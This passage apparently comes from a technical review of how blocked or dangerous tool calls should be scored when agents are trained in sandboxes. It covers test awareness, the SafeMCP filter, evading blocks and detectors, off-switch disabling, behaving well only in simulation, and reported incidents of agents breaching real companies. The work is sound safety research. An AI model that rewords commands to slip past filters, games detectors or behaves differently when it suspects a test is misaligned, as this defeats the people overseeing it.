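Later emulators keep better track of what has happened. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the emulating model has a structured record of the episode that it must read before deciding what a call changes. It also has instructions to stay consistent with earlier replies and reproduce failures the real environment would produce. With a design like this, the deletion would go into the record, and later queries would find no orders table.

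Developers now use emulated tools to train agents as well as test them. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to invent tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and judge the results. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes a setup that runs code for real but simulates services with fixed rules or a language model.

Simple simulators reproduce errors poorly, which matters to a trainer who plans to refuse calls. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, with 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. The baseline simulator gave generic error messages, while the real server returned specific codes in its own format. Simulated tools written to follow the server's behavior more closely scored roughly three times as high on similarity to the real replies.

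The best realism figures come from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed part of about 120,000 coding-agent sessions with a new model while another model imitated the tools. The imitating model had the original session, a container holding the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. It could run many commands in the container and return the true output, so the method combines emulation with a disposable copy.

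A judge model then saw the real and the simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all four aids, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, so a different judge might have spotted more of the simulations.

### Whether agents notice, and what they do then

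A model that recognizes the sandbox could learn to behave well only there. Most of the evidence on recognition comes from safety tests, which resemble training sandboxes. But a model goes through the same sandbox many times during training, so it probably has a better chance to learn the sandbox's quirks than it would in a test.

Models can identify tests well when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Models mention unprompted that they may be in a test much less often. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.018%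 of real conversations.

Small defects in a simulated environment can reveal to agents that it isn't real. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports that agents noticed placeholder names and sensor timestamps that counted up from zero. The developers fixed both and made each tool call advance the simulated clock slightly. In the 672 episodes they then analyzed, the agents' reports mentioned simulation three times and never claimed that the agent was in one, though agents may have suspected it without writing it down. An advancing clock can itself be a clue, since the agents in *Trilemma* (2026) worked out that their environment was simulated mostly by noticing that time advanced with each tool call.

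Blocking a call may also lead an agent to suspect a test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs for signs of such suspicion and found that the clear cases were mostly in one model, Gemini Pro, in runs where its path was blocked. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and the search couldn't cover encrypted reasoning, but it gives trainers a reason to make refusals look like errors the agent would meet anyway.

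Suspicion changes behavior in both directions:

- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, and the other two open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often when suspicious. In one episode, though, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behavior in a simulated test, then decided that the test probably wanted the dangerous step and carried it out.
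- *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a partial re-creation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, reports the opposite effect. The model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its capabilities, and this encouraged it to try inventive hacks outside the task's scope.

The SayDo comparison shows only a correlation, which may arise because the episodes that look most like tests also have the most obvious dangers. Experiments that directly change models' awareness of being tested are better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who raised or lowered this awareness and found that the size and direction of the effect differed between models. It also cites evidence that models can behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even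 when they never mention a test. A trainer therefore can't rule this out by reading an agent's reasoning.

A wrong guess can do real damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic found the three cases in a review of 141,006 runs.

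In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In two of them, it wrongly concluded that the company was deliberately part of the exercise, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). An internal research model stopped when it recognized it had reached a real production system, Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports.

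The incident is relevant to two of the five answers. A disposable copy contains harm only if its connections to the outside are actually closed. If the sandbox fakes results and the agent learns to recognize them, the agent may start to treat it as acceptable to damage any database it believes is simulated.

A sandbox can't always be made more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The trainer of the database agent has an easier job, because deleting a table is an ordinary hazard for a coding agent. The sandbox should give a reply the agent could get in real use, such as a permission error or the true result of a command. If the trainer fakes success, the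 sandbox should track the consequences for the rest of the episode.

### Withholding tools: SafeMCP

If the sandbox withholds a tool, the agent can't call it, so no convincing reply is needed. But it is hard to know which tools to withhold, because a tool may be harmless now and dangerous two steps later. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that looks ahead. It runs on the server that provides the tools and works with agents that find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models with software and data.

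At each step, the agent asks for the available tools and SafeMCP returns a filtered list. When the agent calls a tool, a trained model predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. In a critical state nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available tool could cause a catastrophic failure. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise the call runs, and SafeMCP removes from the agent's next list any tools that could make the new state unsafe. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator access would have switched off a firewall to keep its connection open. Without the tool for doing that, it configures specific ports instead.

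Wang and colleagues trained the predicting model from Qwen3-8B, a small general model, in three stages. It first learned to predict the next state and later unsafe steps, then imitated 2,000 worked examples, and finally went through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct safety labels and for removing the right tools. The tool reward gives partial credit for a nearly correct list of tools to remove. Without that credit, the filter became too cautious, and the agent's score on harmless requests fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

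On ToolEmu's 144 cases, SafeMCP improved safety a great deal and usually cost some usefulness.

| Agent | Safety without defense | Safety with SafeMCP | Utility without defense | Utility with SafeMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

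Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable agent to begin with, lost the most utility. With GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP wrongly blocked about 1% of 176 harmless requests from AgentHarm. On the paper's own test of 112 prompts about agents that acquire more power than they need, safety scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.97.

All of these agents are old. A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues built their training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm and then tested on both. They list transfer to new domains as an open problem. The results show that a model can learn which tools to remove in settings like those it trained on.

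If a trainer withholds the deletion function, the agent never proposes the deletion and so receives no attempt penalty. It also gets no practice at leaving the function alone, practice it would need if a customer later provided the function.

### How a learner adapts to a block

Over thousands of episodes, the learning algorithm may respond to the block as well. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out which algorithms do. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, rules for how actions change states, and rewards. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element:

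$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \text{the probability that the environment executes } a \text{ in state } s \text{ when the agent's policy is } \pi$$

If the sandbox blocks nothing, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s)$. Withholding forbidden actions sets their $P_A$ to zero and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions. Refusal and substitution move the probability of every forbidden action to a replacement action, which for refusal is doing nothing. Faked success fits less well, because in this model the learner sees the true state. $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who first checks what the agent would do in other states.

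A learner that adapts to $P_A$ can gain reward in two ways, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive and an adversarial policy incentive. With a state incentive, the agent changes its situation so that the block restricts it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. A coding agent might edit the block's configuration file. With a policy incentive, the agent changes its own behavior so that the block doesn't trigger, for instance by rewording the deletion command. Langlois and Everitt cite a case of this in which an agent trained by Saunders and colleagues learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter.

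Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, has neither incentive. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from executing $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward $r$ and new state $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Here $a$ is the action the environment executed. If the block turns a deletion into doing nothing, Q-learning updates its estimate for doing nothing and leaves the one for deletion alone. The maximum over $a'$ also assumes that the environment will execute the best-looking next action, whether or not a block would stop it. The estimates therefore approach the values for a world without a block. Langlois and Everitt's proof extends a 2016 result by Orseau and Armstrong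 on agents that people can interrupt.

The proof requires the environment to keep executing every action in every state. A perfect block breaks that condition because the deletion never runs, so its estimated value never changes. Q-learning is then not guaranteed to ignore the block.

Evolution strategies instead maximize reward directly. They try many variations of a policy and move toward those that earn more total reward. That total includes the effect of the sandbox blocking a dangerous call, so the best policy is whichever earns the most with the block in place, even if it does so by evading the block.

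Sarsa replaces Q-learning's maximum over next actions with the estimate for one next action. If that action comes from the agent's own policy ("virtual" Sarsa), the algorithm ignores the block, as Q-learning does. If it is the action that was executed ("empirical" Sarsa), the algorithm accounts for future interventions but not the present one, so it has only the state incentive.

### The simulation-oversight, off-switch and whisky experiments

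Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where the agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

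They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps in 100 independent runs, and all 100 runs of each algorithm reached the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs, including the one-in-ten reversals.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
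| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, but needed orders of magnitude more training data to learn this. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa were caught almost every time and kept trying. Langlois and Everitt say these two are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that the reward has a flaw. The policy that evolution strategies found is more worrying for someone training agents in a sandbox, because it behaves well where the trainer checks.

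The paper also reports experiments in two grid worlds from earlier research. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment replaces 90% of its actions with random ones. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. Some virtual Sarsa runs in the off-switch world switched between strategies during training. The paper gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another.

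No algorithm behaved well in both worlds, because ignoring interventions helps with an off switch but hurts with whisky. A designer can get both right by choosing what the learner records. If the learner records the action it chose, before drunkenness changes that action, the drunkenness becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

### What carries over to language models

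Policy-gradient training of a language model also records the action the model chose, because the update applies to the text of the proposed call. This suggests that it will adapt to the block. Langlois and Everitt do not prove this for policy-gradient methods, so what follows is an inference, though a short calculation supports it. With $h_t$ for the history, $a_t$ for the proposed call and $o_t$ for the sandbox's reply, the probability of an episode is

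$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(h_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The model's parameters $\theta$ appear only in $\pi_\theta$. As long as the block responds to the call and the history, its behavior sits inside $p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$ and drops out when we differentiate the logarithm. That leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

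where the average is over episodes with the block switched on. The update therefore pushes toward whatever earns the most reward with the block in place, as direct reward maximization does. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) proves a matching result for controllers with a safety filter that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

That condition fails when the response to a call depends on the policy itself, as with a supervisor who tests the model elsewhere before allowing a call, or a block that the trainer keeps updating to match the model. The calculation then leaves something out. The one policy-gradient test in Langlois and Everitt's paper was such a case. The agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favored whichever options the policy rated unlikely. Evolution strategies learned to use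 this reversal and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning's −0.46. Langlois and Everitt left REINFORCE's behavior for future work.

Training reinforces only what a model tries, so an evasion that never occurs in the sampled episodes isn't reinforced. A language model also starts with habits from earlier training, unlike the agents in these small worlds. Still, if a reworded deletion command gets past the block and the test passes, the update makes that rewording more likely next time. A trainer using these methods can't count on the algorithm to ignore the block, and has to use the reward to influence how the agent responds to it.

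## Calculating what each scoring rule teaches

Designers of controllers had to decide how to score a blocked action before trainers of language models did. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and the environment returns the reward for the safe one. The learner can score the safe action directly, but it also has to score the unsafe action it proposed, and there are two ways to do that.

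- The learner can give the unsafe action a punishment, meaning some negative reward. It then learns that the action is unsafe in that state without ever having carried it out.
- The learner can give the unsafe action the reward that the safe replacement earned. Unsafe actions may then be part of the best policy, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing them.

The shield has to stay on after training under either rule. If the unsafe action receives the replacement's reward, the agent never has to learn to avoid it. Punishment discourages the action, but the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, because the agent may never have tried them in some situations or may expect to gain more from proposing them than the punishment takes away.

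### Two other update rules

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a harsher punishment. A person, or a program standing in for one, checks each proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the checker blocks it and returns the agent's current state with a very bad reward. In one example, a grid has a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. An agent that tries to step into the lava stays where it is and receives −200 or worse, with no sign that anyone intervened. The paper uses the same mechanism with a reward of only −0.01 for a wasteful action, a taxi trying to drop off its passenger in the wrong place.

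Because the penalty is at least as large as the real loss, what the agent learns about the lava should stay roughly true if someone later removes the block. This holds only for actions the agent has tried. In a small world, Abel and colleagues store each blocked action in a table, and the person can stop watching after the agent has tried every catastrophic action once. A shell allows endless variants of the same deletion, so the table would never be complete. For large environments, Abel and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the person's decisions. They note that it would have to recognize every catastrophic action, even as the mix of actions changes while the agent learns.

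Bista's rule that value estimates should follow the executed action avoids crediting the deletion command with a reward it never earned, but it also teaches the agent nothing about deletion. Bista warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports this warning, since agents that received no feedback on blocked actions failed to learn the safety constraint. The paper also tests a version that gives a penalty of 100 for each blocked action.

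Language-model training usually scores the whole episode, so a blocked deletion command gets credit for whatever reward the rest of the episode earns unless the trainer subtracts a penalty. Similarly, when a shield replaces an unsafe action, the unsafe action gets credit for the replacement's reward.

### What one try is worth

We can calculate when trying the deletion raises the agent's expected score in the database test. The numbers are invented, but the comparisons between them also hold for other values.

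- $V = 0.6$ is the value of the safe route, for instance because the repair succeeds six times in ten and a passing test pays 1.
- $G = 1$ is the reward when the deletion gets past the block and the test passes.
- $b = 0.95$ is the chance that the sandbox blocks a deletion command. (This is unrelated to the baseline $b$ in the update formula.)
- $H$ is now the price of an executed harm, the $\lambda_H$ of the earlier formulas.
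- $p$ is the price of each attempt, the earlier $\lambda_A$.

An agent that tries the deletion once, and repairs the code if the sandbox refuses, can expect $(1-b)(G-H) + bV - p$. Subtracting $V$ gives its gain over going straight to the repair:

$$\text{gain} = (1-b)(G-H-V) - p$$

| Sandbox and scoring | Gain from trying once |
|---|---|
| Perfect block, outcome penalty only ($b=1$, $p=0$) | 0 |
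| Faked success passes the test, harm not scored | +0.4 |
| Block stops 95%, no penalty of either kind | +0.02 |
| Block stops 95%, outcome penalty $H=1$ | −0.03 |
| Block stops 95%, attempt penalty $p=0.05$ | −0.03 |

With a perfect block and only an outcome penalty, the gain is zero however large $H$ is. Nothing discourages attempts, so the model keeps the tendency it had from earlier training. Individual episodes still shift that tendency. If the agent proposes the deletion, gets a refusal and then repairs the code successfully, the episode scores 1 against an average of 0.6, and the update makes both the deletion command and the repair more likely. If the repair fails, the update makes the deletion command less likely, and on average the two effects cancel.

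A price that adjusts itself does not solve this. Bista describes methods that raise the penalty when the measured cost exceeds a budget and lower it when the cost is below the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the measured cost, $d$ the budget and $\eta$ the speed of adjustment. If $C$ counts executed harms and the block never fails, $C$ is always zero, so with any positive budget the penalty shrinks to zero. Blocked calls can affect the penalty only if $C$ counts attempts.

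Faked success is much worse than a perfect block if the test accepts the fake. The deletion then always earns 1, against 0.6 for the repair. This gain of 0.4 is twenty times the expected gain from attempting the deletion against the 95% block. The invented replies in *Delegated Misalignment* are a sensible way to observe what agents do, but a trainer who reused the design would need to ensure that the faked reply earns no task reward, or score the simulated harm.

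If the block sometimes lets a call through and harm carries no penalty, a penalty above 0.02 per call deters a single try. The outcome penalty also deters it, but only if $H$ exceeds $G - V = 0.4$. That threshold doesn't depend on how often the block fails, but the size of the loss from trying does.

### Probing until blocked

An agent that isn't penalized for blocked attempts has no reason to stop after one. Suppose it has 20 variants of the deletion command, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the block, and harm is not scored. The chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$. The agent stops at the first success and repairs the code if every variant fails, so probing raises its expected reward by $0.64 \times 0.4 \approx 0.26$ over going straight to the repair.

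The penalty required then depends on whether the trainer applies it once per episode or to every call. A once-per-episode penalty must exceed 0.26, and this threshold rises with the number of tries that fit into an episode. A per-call penalty still only has to exceed 0.02, because each further try has the same 5% chance of gaining 0.4.

| Tries in one episode | Chance that at least one gets through | A single charge per episode must exceed |
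|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.37 |

A cap on the total penalty has the same weakness as a single penalty, because further attempts add nothing once the agent reaches the cap. If the penalty depends on the share of calls that are dangerous, rather than their number, the agent can reduce it by making many harmless calls.

Penalties designed for other problems sometimes also discourage harmful attempts. *SENTINEL* includes a deduction for consecutive tool calls that make no meaningful progress. This would cover a run of refused deletions, though an agent that does some useful work between tries may avoid the deduction.

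The assumption of independent tries is also too favorable to the trainer, because an agent that reads a refusal knows which wording failed and can try another. If the block misses exactly one of the 20 wordings, the agent will find the gap within 20 tries, and in 10.5 on average. The expected gain is $0.4 - 10.5p$, so the penalty per call has to exceed 0.038 to deter this search, nearly double the earlier figure. An error message that names the forbidden pattern shortens the search. If it cuts the average to five tries, the penalty has to exceed 0.08.

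Learning across episodes matters more. When a variant gets through and the test passes, the update makes that variant more likely, so in later episodes the agent tends to begin with a command that works. For that command $b$ is 0 and the gain is $0.4 - H - p$. If the trainer doesn't score harm, the penalty per call now has to exceed 0.4 to deter the agent. A penalty of 0.03 was enough to deter a blind try but won't deter this command.

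There is some evidence that language models settle into such strategies and stay there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in text versions of small grid worlds, giving them a visible reward while also tracking a hidden safety goal. During reinforcement learning, the agents locked into strategies that scored well on the visible reward before they came across the safe policy. This happened in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and longer histories, prompts to explore and finer assignment of credit to individual steps did not fix it. The researchers list a direct demonstration on coding or tool-using agents as a next step, so this evidence is suggestive at most for the database test.

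### Ending the episode at the first block

The trainer can also end the episode as soon as the sandbox blocks a call and give it no task reward. The sandbox blocks the deletion 95 times in 100, so trying it is then worth $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$, while the repair is worth 0.6. No explicit penalty is needed, because a blocked agent can no longer fall back on the safe route. Ending the episode also makes probing within it impossible.

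*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a related method for controllers. The method sets the learning signal from everything after the first unsafe step to zero, which prevents conflict between the learned policy and the shield. In the database test, a successful repair after a refused deletion would then no longer reinforce the deletion.

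Ending the episode has three weak points. The first is that it deters least when the agent has little to lose. If the agent has no idea how to repair the code, $V$ is close to 0, and a 5% chance of scoring 1 is worth more than that. These are also the tasks where a shortcut is most tempting. A small attempt penalty fixes this, since any $p$ above 0.05 makes the gamble a loss even when $V$ is 0.

It also doesn't discourage a command that the agent has already learned will get through, because the block never triggers. That command still earns 1 against 0.6, unless the trainer scores the harm or penalizes the attempt in another way.

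The third problem is that the block can stop harmless calls. If a repair takes ten calls and the block wrongly stops 1% of safe calls, the agent finishes about 90% of its repairs and the value of the safe route falls from 0.6 to 0.54. If the block wrongly stops 7% of safe calls, the agent finishes fewer than half of its repairs and the value falls to 0.29. The agent also loses practice at carrying on sensibly when a tool refuses a request, which it needs to do after training.

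### When the penalty falls on safe work

So far every threshold has been a minimum, and a cautious trainer might respond by setting $p$ very high. False flags put a ceiling on it. Let $f$ be the chance that an episode of safe work draws a wrong charge, and suppose an agent that declines the task earns 0. Working is then worth $V - fp$, which is better than declining only while

$$V > f\,p$$

For a hard task with $V = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, any penalty above 2 makes refusal the better policy. The agent then learns to avoid the penalty by not doing the task, which makes its rate of attempted harmful actions look excellent.

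Wrong penalties add up over a long task. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe calls, a repair of ten calls receives 0.1 wrong penalties on average. TS-Guard, the model judge that flagged 7% of the safe calls in AgentDojo, would impose 0.7 on a repair of that length if it performed the same way on database work. The table gives the range of penalty sizes at which safe work is the agent's best option, both for an agent that can't reliably get past the 95% block and for one that has found a command the block misses. These ranges apply when harm itself is not scored and the trainer penalizes every dangerous call, including those the block misses.

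| Value of the safe route | Wrong charges per safe episode | Agent facing the 95% block | Agent that knows a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 to 6 | 0.44 to 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 to 2 | 0.89 to 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 0.86 | no price works |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.04 to 0.29 | no price works |

Where no attempt penalty works on its own, a low one leaves the shortcut worth more than the repair, and one high enough to reverse that makes the repair worth less than doing nothing. Adding an outcome penalty can make some attempt penalties work again. With $p = 0.1$ and $H = 1$ in the last row, the repair is worth $0.2 - 0.07 = 0.13$, and a deletion that gets through is worth $1 - 1 - 0.1 = -0.1$. $H$ can be large without much reducing the value of the repair, because the trainer can score executed harm by checking whether the table still exists, and that check rarely penalizes safe work by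 mistake. This is a good reason to use both penalties when the block lets some deletions through.

Some checks block safe actions by design. Krasowski and colleagues describe controller checks that overestimate the set of states an action could lead to, so they never pass an unsafe action but sometimes reject a safe one. A trainer who penalizes every rejection by such a check also penalizes some safe actions. Even without a penalty, a strict shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* kept a game-playing agent from collecting apples whenever there was the slightest risk of a collision.

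Abel and colleagues prove a result that helps with setting the margin. Suppose the designer's estimate of each action's value is within $\beta$ of the truth. The best action may look $\beta$ worse than it is and a rival $\beta$ better, so the best action's estimate is never more than $2\beta$ below the top estimate. A block that removes only actions more than $2\beta$ below the top therefore never removes the best one, but it may let through actions up to $4\beta$ worse than the best, or 0.4 worse when $\beta = 0.1$. Better estimates reduce both wrong blocks and allowed mistakes, while changing the margin reduces one and increases the other.

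The trainer can also make declining less attractive. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a reward of 1.0 when the model complies with a sensitive request, 0 when it refuses one unnecessarily, and at most 0.5 for a safe response to one. In the database test, the trainer could similarly subtract 0.5 when the agent declines a repair that the trainer knows to be possible. Attempting the repair then scores better than declining as long as $V - fp$ exceeds −0.5, and in the hard task the ceiling on $p$ rises from 2 to 7. The trainer has to know which requests are legitimate, because the same deduction on a request that the agent should refuse would teach it to comply.

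### Why rare harms are a noisy signal

The last two rows of the first table show the same average loss from trying, −0.03. One rule subtracts 0.05 for every attempt, and the other subtracts 1 for the one attempt in twenty that gets through. A training algorithm with unlimited data would learn the same thing from both, but real training runs include far fewer dangerous calls.

Suppose the trainer runs eight episodes of the same request and the agent tries the deletion once in each. The attempt penalty applies to all eight episodes. With the outcome penalty, there is a 66% chance that no deletion gets through and no episode is penalized. In the remaining batches, one or two episodes score badly, while the others score as well as ordinary repairs even though they contain the same deletion command. The update then combines a push against the command from the penalized episodes with a push toward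 it from the others.

The problem gets worse if the trainer raises $H$ to keep the average at 0.05 as the block improves. The standard deviation measures how much the penalty typically varies at random from one attempt to the next. The final column gives the number of attempts needed for the uncertainty in the measured average to fall to half the average.

| Share of deletions the block stops | $H$ that averages 0.05 per attempt | Expected harms in 100 attempts | Standard deviation | Attempts needed |
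|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 5 | 0.22 | about 80 |
| 99% | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | about 400 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 0.1 | 1.58 | about 4,000 |

In the last row, a run with 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no executed harm. If an executed harm occurs, that episode scores −49 in a batch where the other scores are between 0 and 1, and the update lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote in that episode, including the useful steps.

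Trainers often shrink extreme rewards to keep such episodes from destabilizing training, but this distorts the calculation. In the recovery-based shielding work, the part of the system that predicts future reward trains on a logarithmic scale, partly to make it less sensitive to the size of rewards. If a trainer replaced each penalty $x$ by $\ln(1+x)$, a penalty of 50 would become 3.9 and average 0.004 per attempt, less than a tenth of the intended amount. An attempt penalty of 0.05 would barely change.

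The noise disappears if every dangerous call runs in a disposable copy, because then every attempt causes the harm that the outcome penalty measures. The noise is therefore a reason not to rely on an outcome penalty when a good block makes harm rare, but not a reason to reject outcome penalties in general.

### When the penalty depends on a detector

The calculations above let the trainer recognize every attempt, whether or not the block stops it. In many sandboxes the same detector does both jobs, so that a call it misses goes through and also escapes the charge. Let $c$ be the chance that the detector catches a given command. If it catches the command, the agent pays $p$ and falls back on the repair, and if it doesn't, the agent collects $G$. Without an outcome penalty, the gain from trying is

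$$(1-c)(G-V) - c\,p$$

In the database test, this is negative when the penalty exceeds $0.4(1-c)/c$, where $c$ is the probability that the detector catches the command. The penalty must exceed about 0.021 for a command that the detector catches 95% of the time, 0.4 for one it catches half the time, and 3.6 for one it catches 10% of the time. No penalty deters a command that the detector never catches.

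A larger penalty also makes evasion more valuable. Suppose two wordings of a command delete the same table, but the detector catches the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. With $p = 0.05$, the agent scores 0.36 more on average with the second wording. With $p = 1$, it scores 1.12 more. The update can therefore lower the rate of detected attempts by making deletion less likely or by making it harder to detect, and raising the penalty strengthens both effects. The agent has to try the second wording during training to learn it, but agents try many things early in training.

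Detectors that read what the model writes are vulnerable to one version of this. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of safety in tool-calling models, describes a model that writes a careful refusal and then calls a file-deletion tool on a piece of evidence. A judge swayed by the refusal would pass the call, and training against that judge would reward writing refusals before harmful calls. The opposite error is also possible. In another example, a call filters job candidates by a field that doesn't exist. The call looks harmful, and a judge could reasonably count it as a violation, but it does nothing when run. *Lumen-bench* checked its labels by replaying stored calls against a representative system state and looking at what changed.

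The trainer can weaken the reward for evasion by scoring attempts with a different check from the one that blocks them. One option is to replay calls in a copy of the environment, since rewording a command doesn't change what happens to the table. Replay takes more compute, so the trainer might replay only a random tenth of the calls that the detector lets through. An agent using a wording that the detector never catches would then be penalized one time in ten, and the penalty for a deletion found this way would have to exceed 4 rather than 0.4. Because replay seldom flags safe work, a penalty that large does less damage there than it would if it came from the detector. It brings back some of the noise that comes with rare, large penalties, which the trainer can reduce by replaying a larger share of the calls.

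## How much a blocked attempt should cost beside a completed harm

A trainer who penalizes both blocked attempts and completed harms has to decide how large the first penalty should be relative to the second. Let $p$ be the penalty for a blocked attempt and $F$ the total penalty for an attempt that causes the harm. Under the combined rule, $F$ is the attempt penalty plus the outcome penalty. When the ratio $r = p/F$ is 1, a blocked deletion receives the same penalty as a real one, and when $r$ is 0, it receives none.

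Courts face the same choice when someone shoots at an enemy and misses, so philosophers, lawyers and economists have already argued for most values of $r$.

### Moral luck

Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) contrasts a principle he finds in Kant, that we should judge people only for what is under their control, with how people actually judge one another. If two drunk drivers swerve onto the sidewalk in the same way and only one kills someone, that driver will probably be charged with manslaughter, while the other will face a much lighter charge and reproach himself much less. Similarly, how guilty a gunman seems can depend on things he never knew about, such as body armor under the victim's coat or a bird that gets in the way of the shot. Nagel uses the term moral luck for cases like these, where part of what a person does depends on factors outside his control and we judge him for it anyway.

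Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt, overall blame seems to match the product of the person's fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would assign no blame to a harmless attempt, just as an outcome penalty would assign it no penalty, even though people still blame a man who shoots at someone and misses.

Nagel doesn't think we can solve the problem by ignoring results, because luck also affects a person's temperament, the situations he meets, and the earlier causes of his choices. For instance, a German who moved to Argentina for work in 1930 and lived there harmlessly might have helped run a Nazi camp had he stayed home. Nagel argues that if we ignored everything luck affects, we would have almost nothing left to judge.

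An agent's record also depends on which tasks it happens to get. If none of them offers a destructive shortcut, its record will be clean even if it would have taken one. Penalizing attempts keeps the penalty from depending on whether a block happened to work, but the number of attempts still depends on the tasks, so two agents' attempt rates are comparable only on the same tasks.

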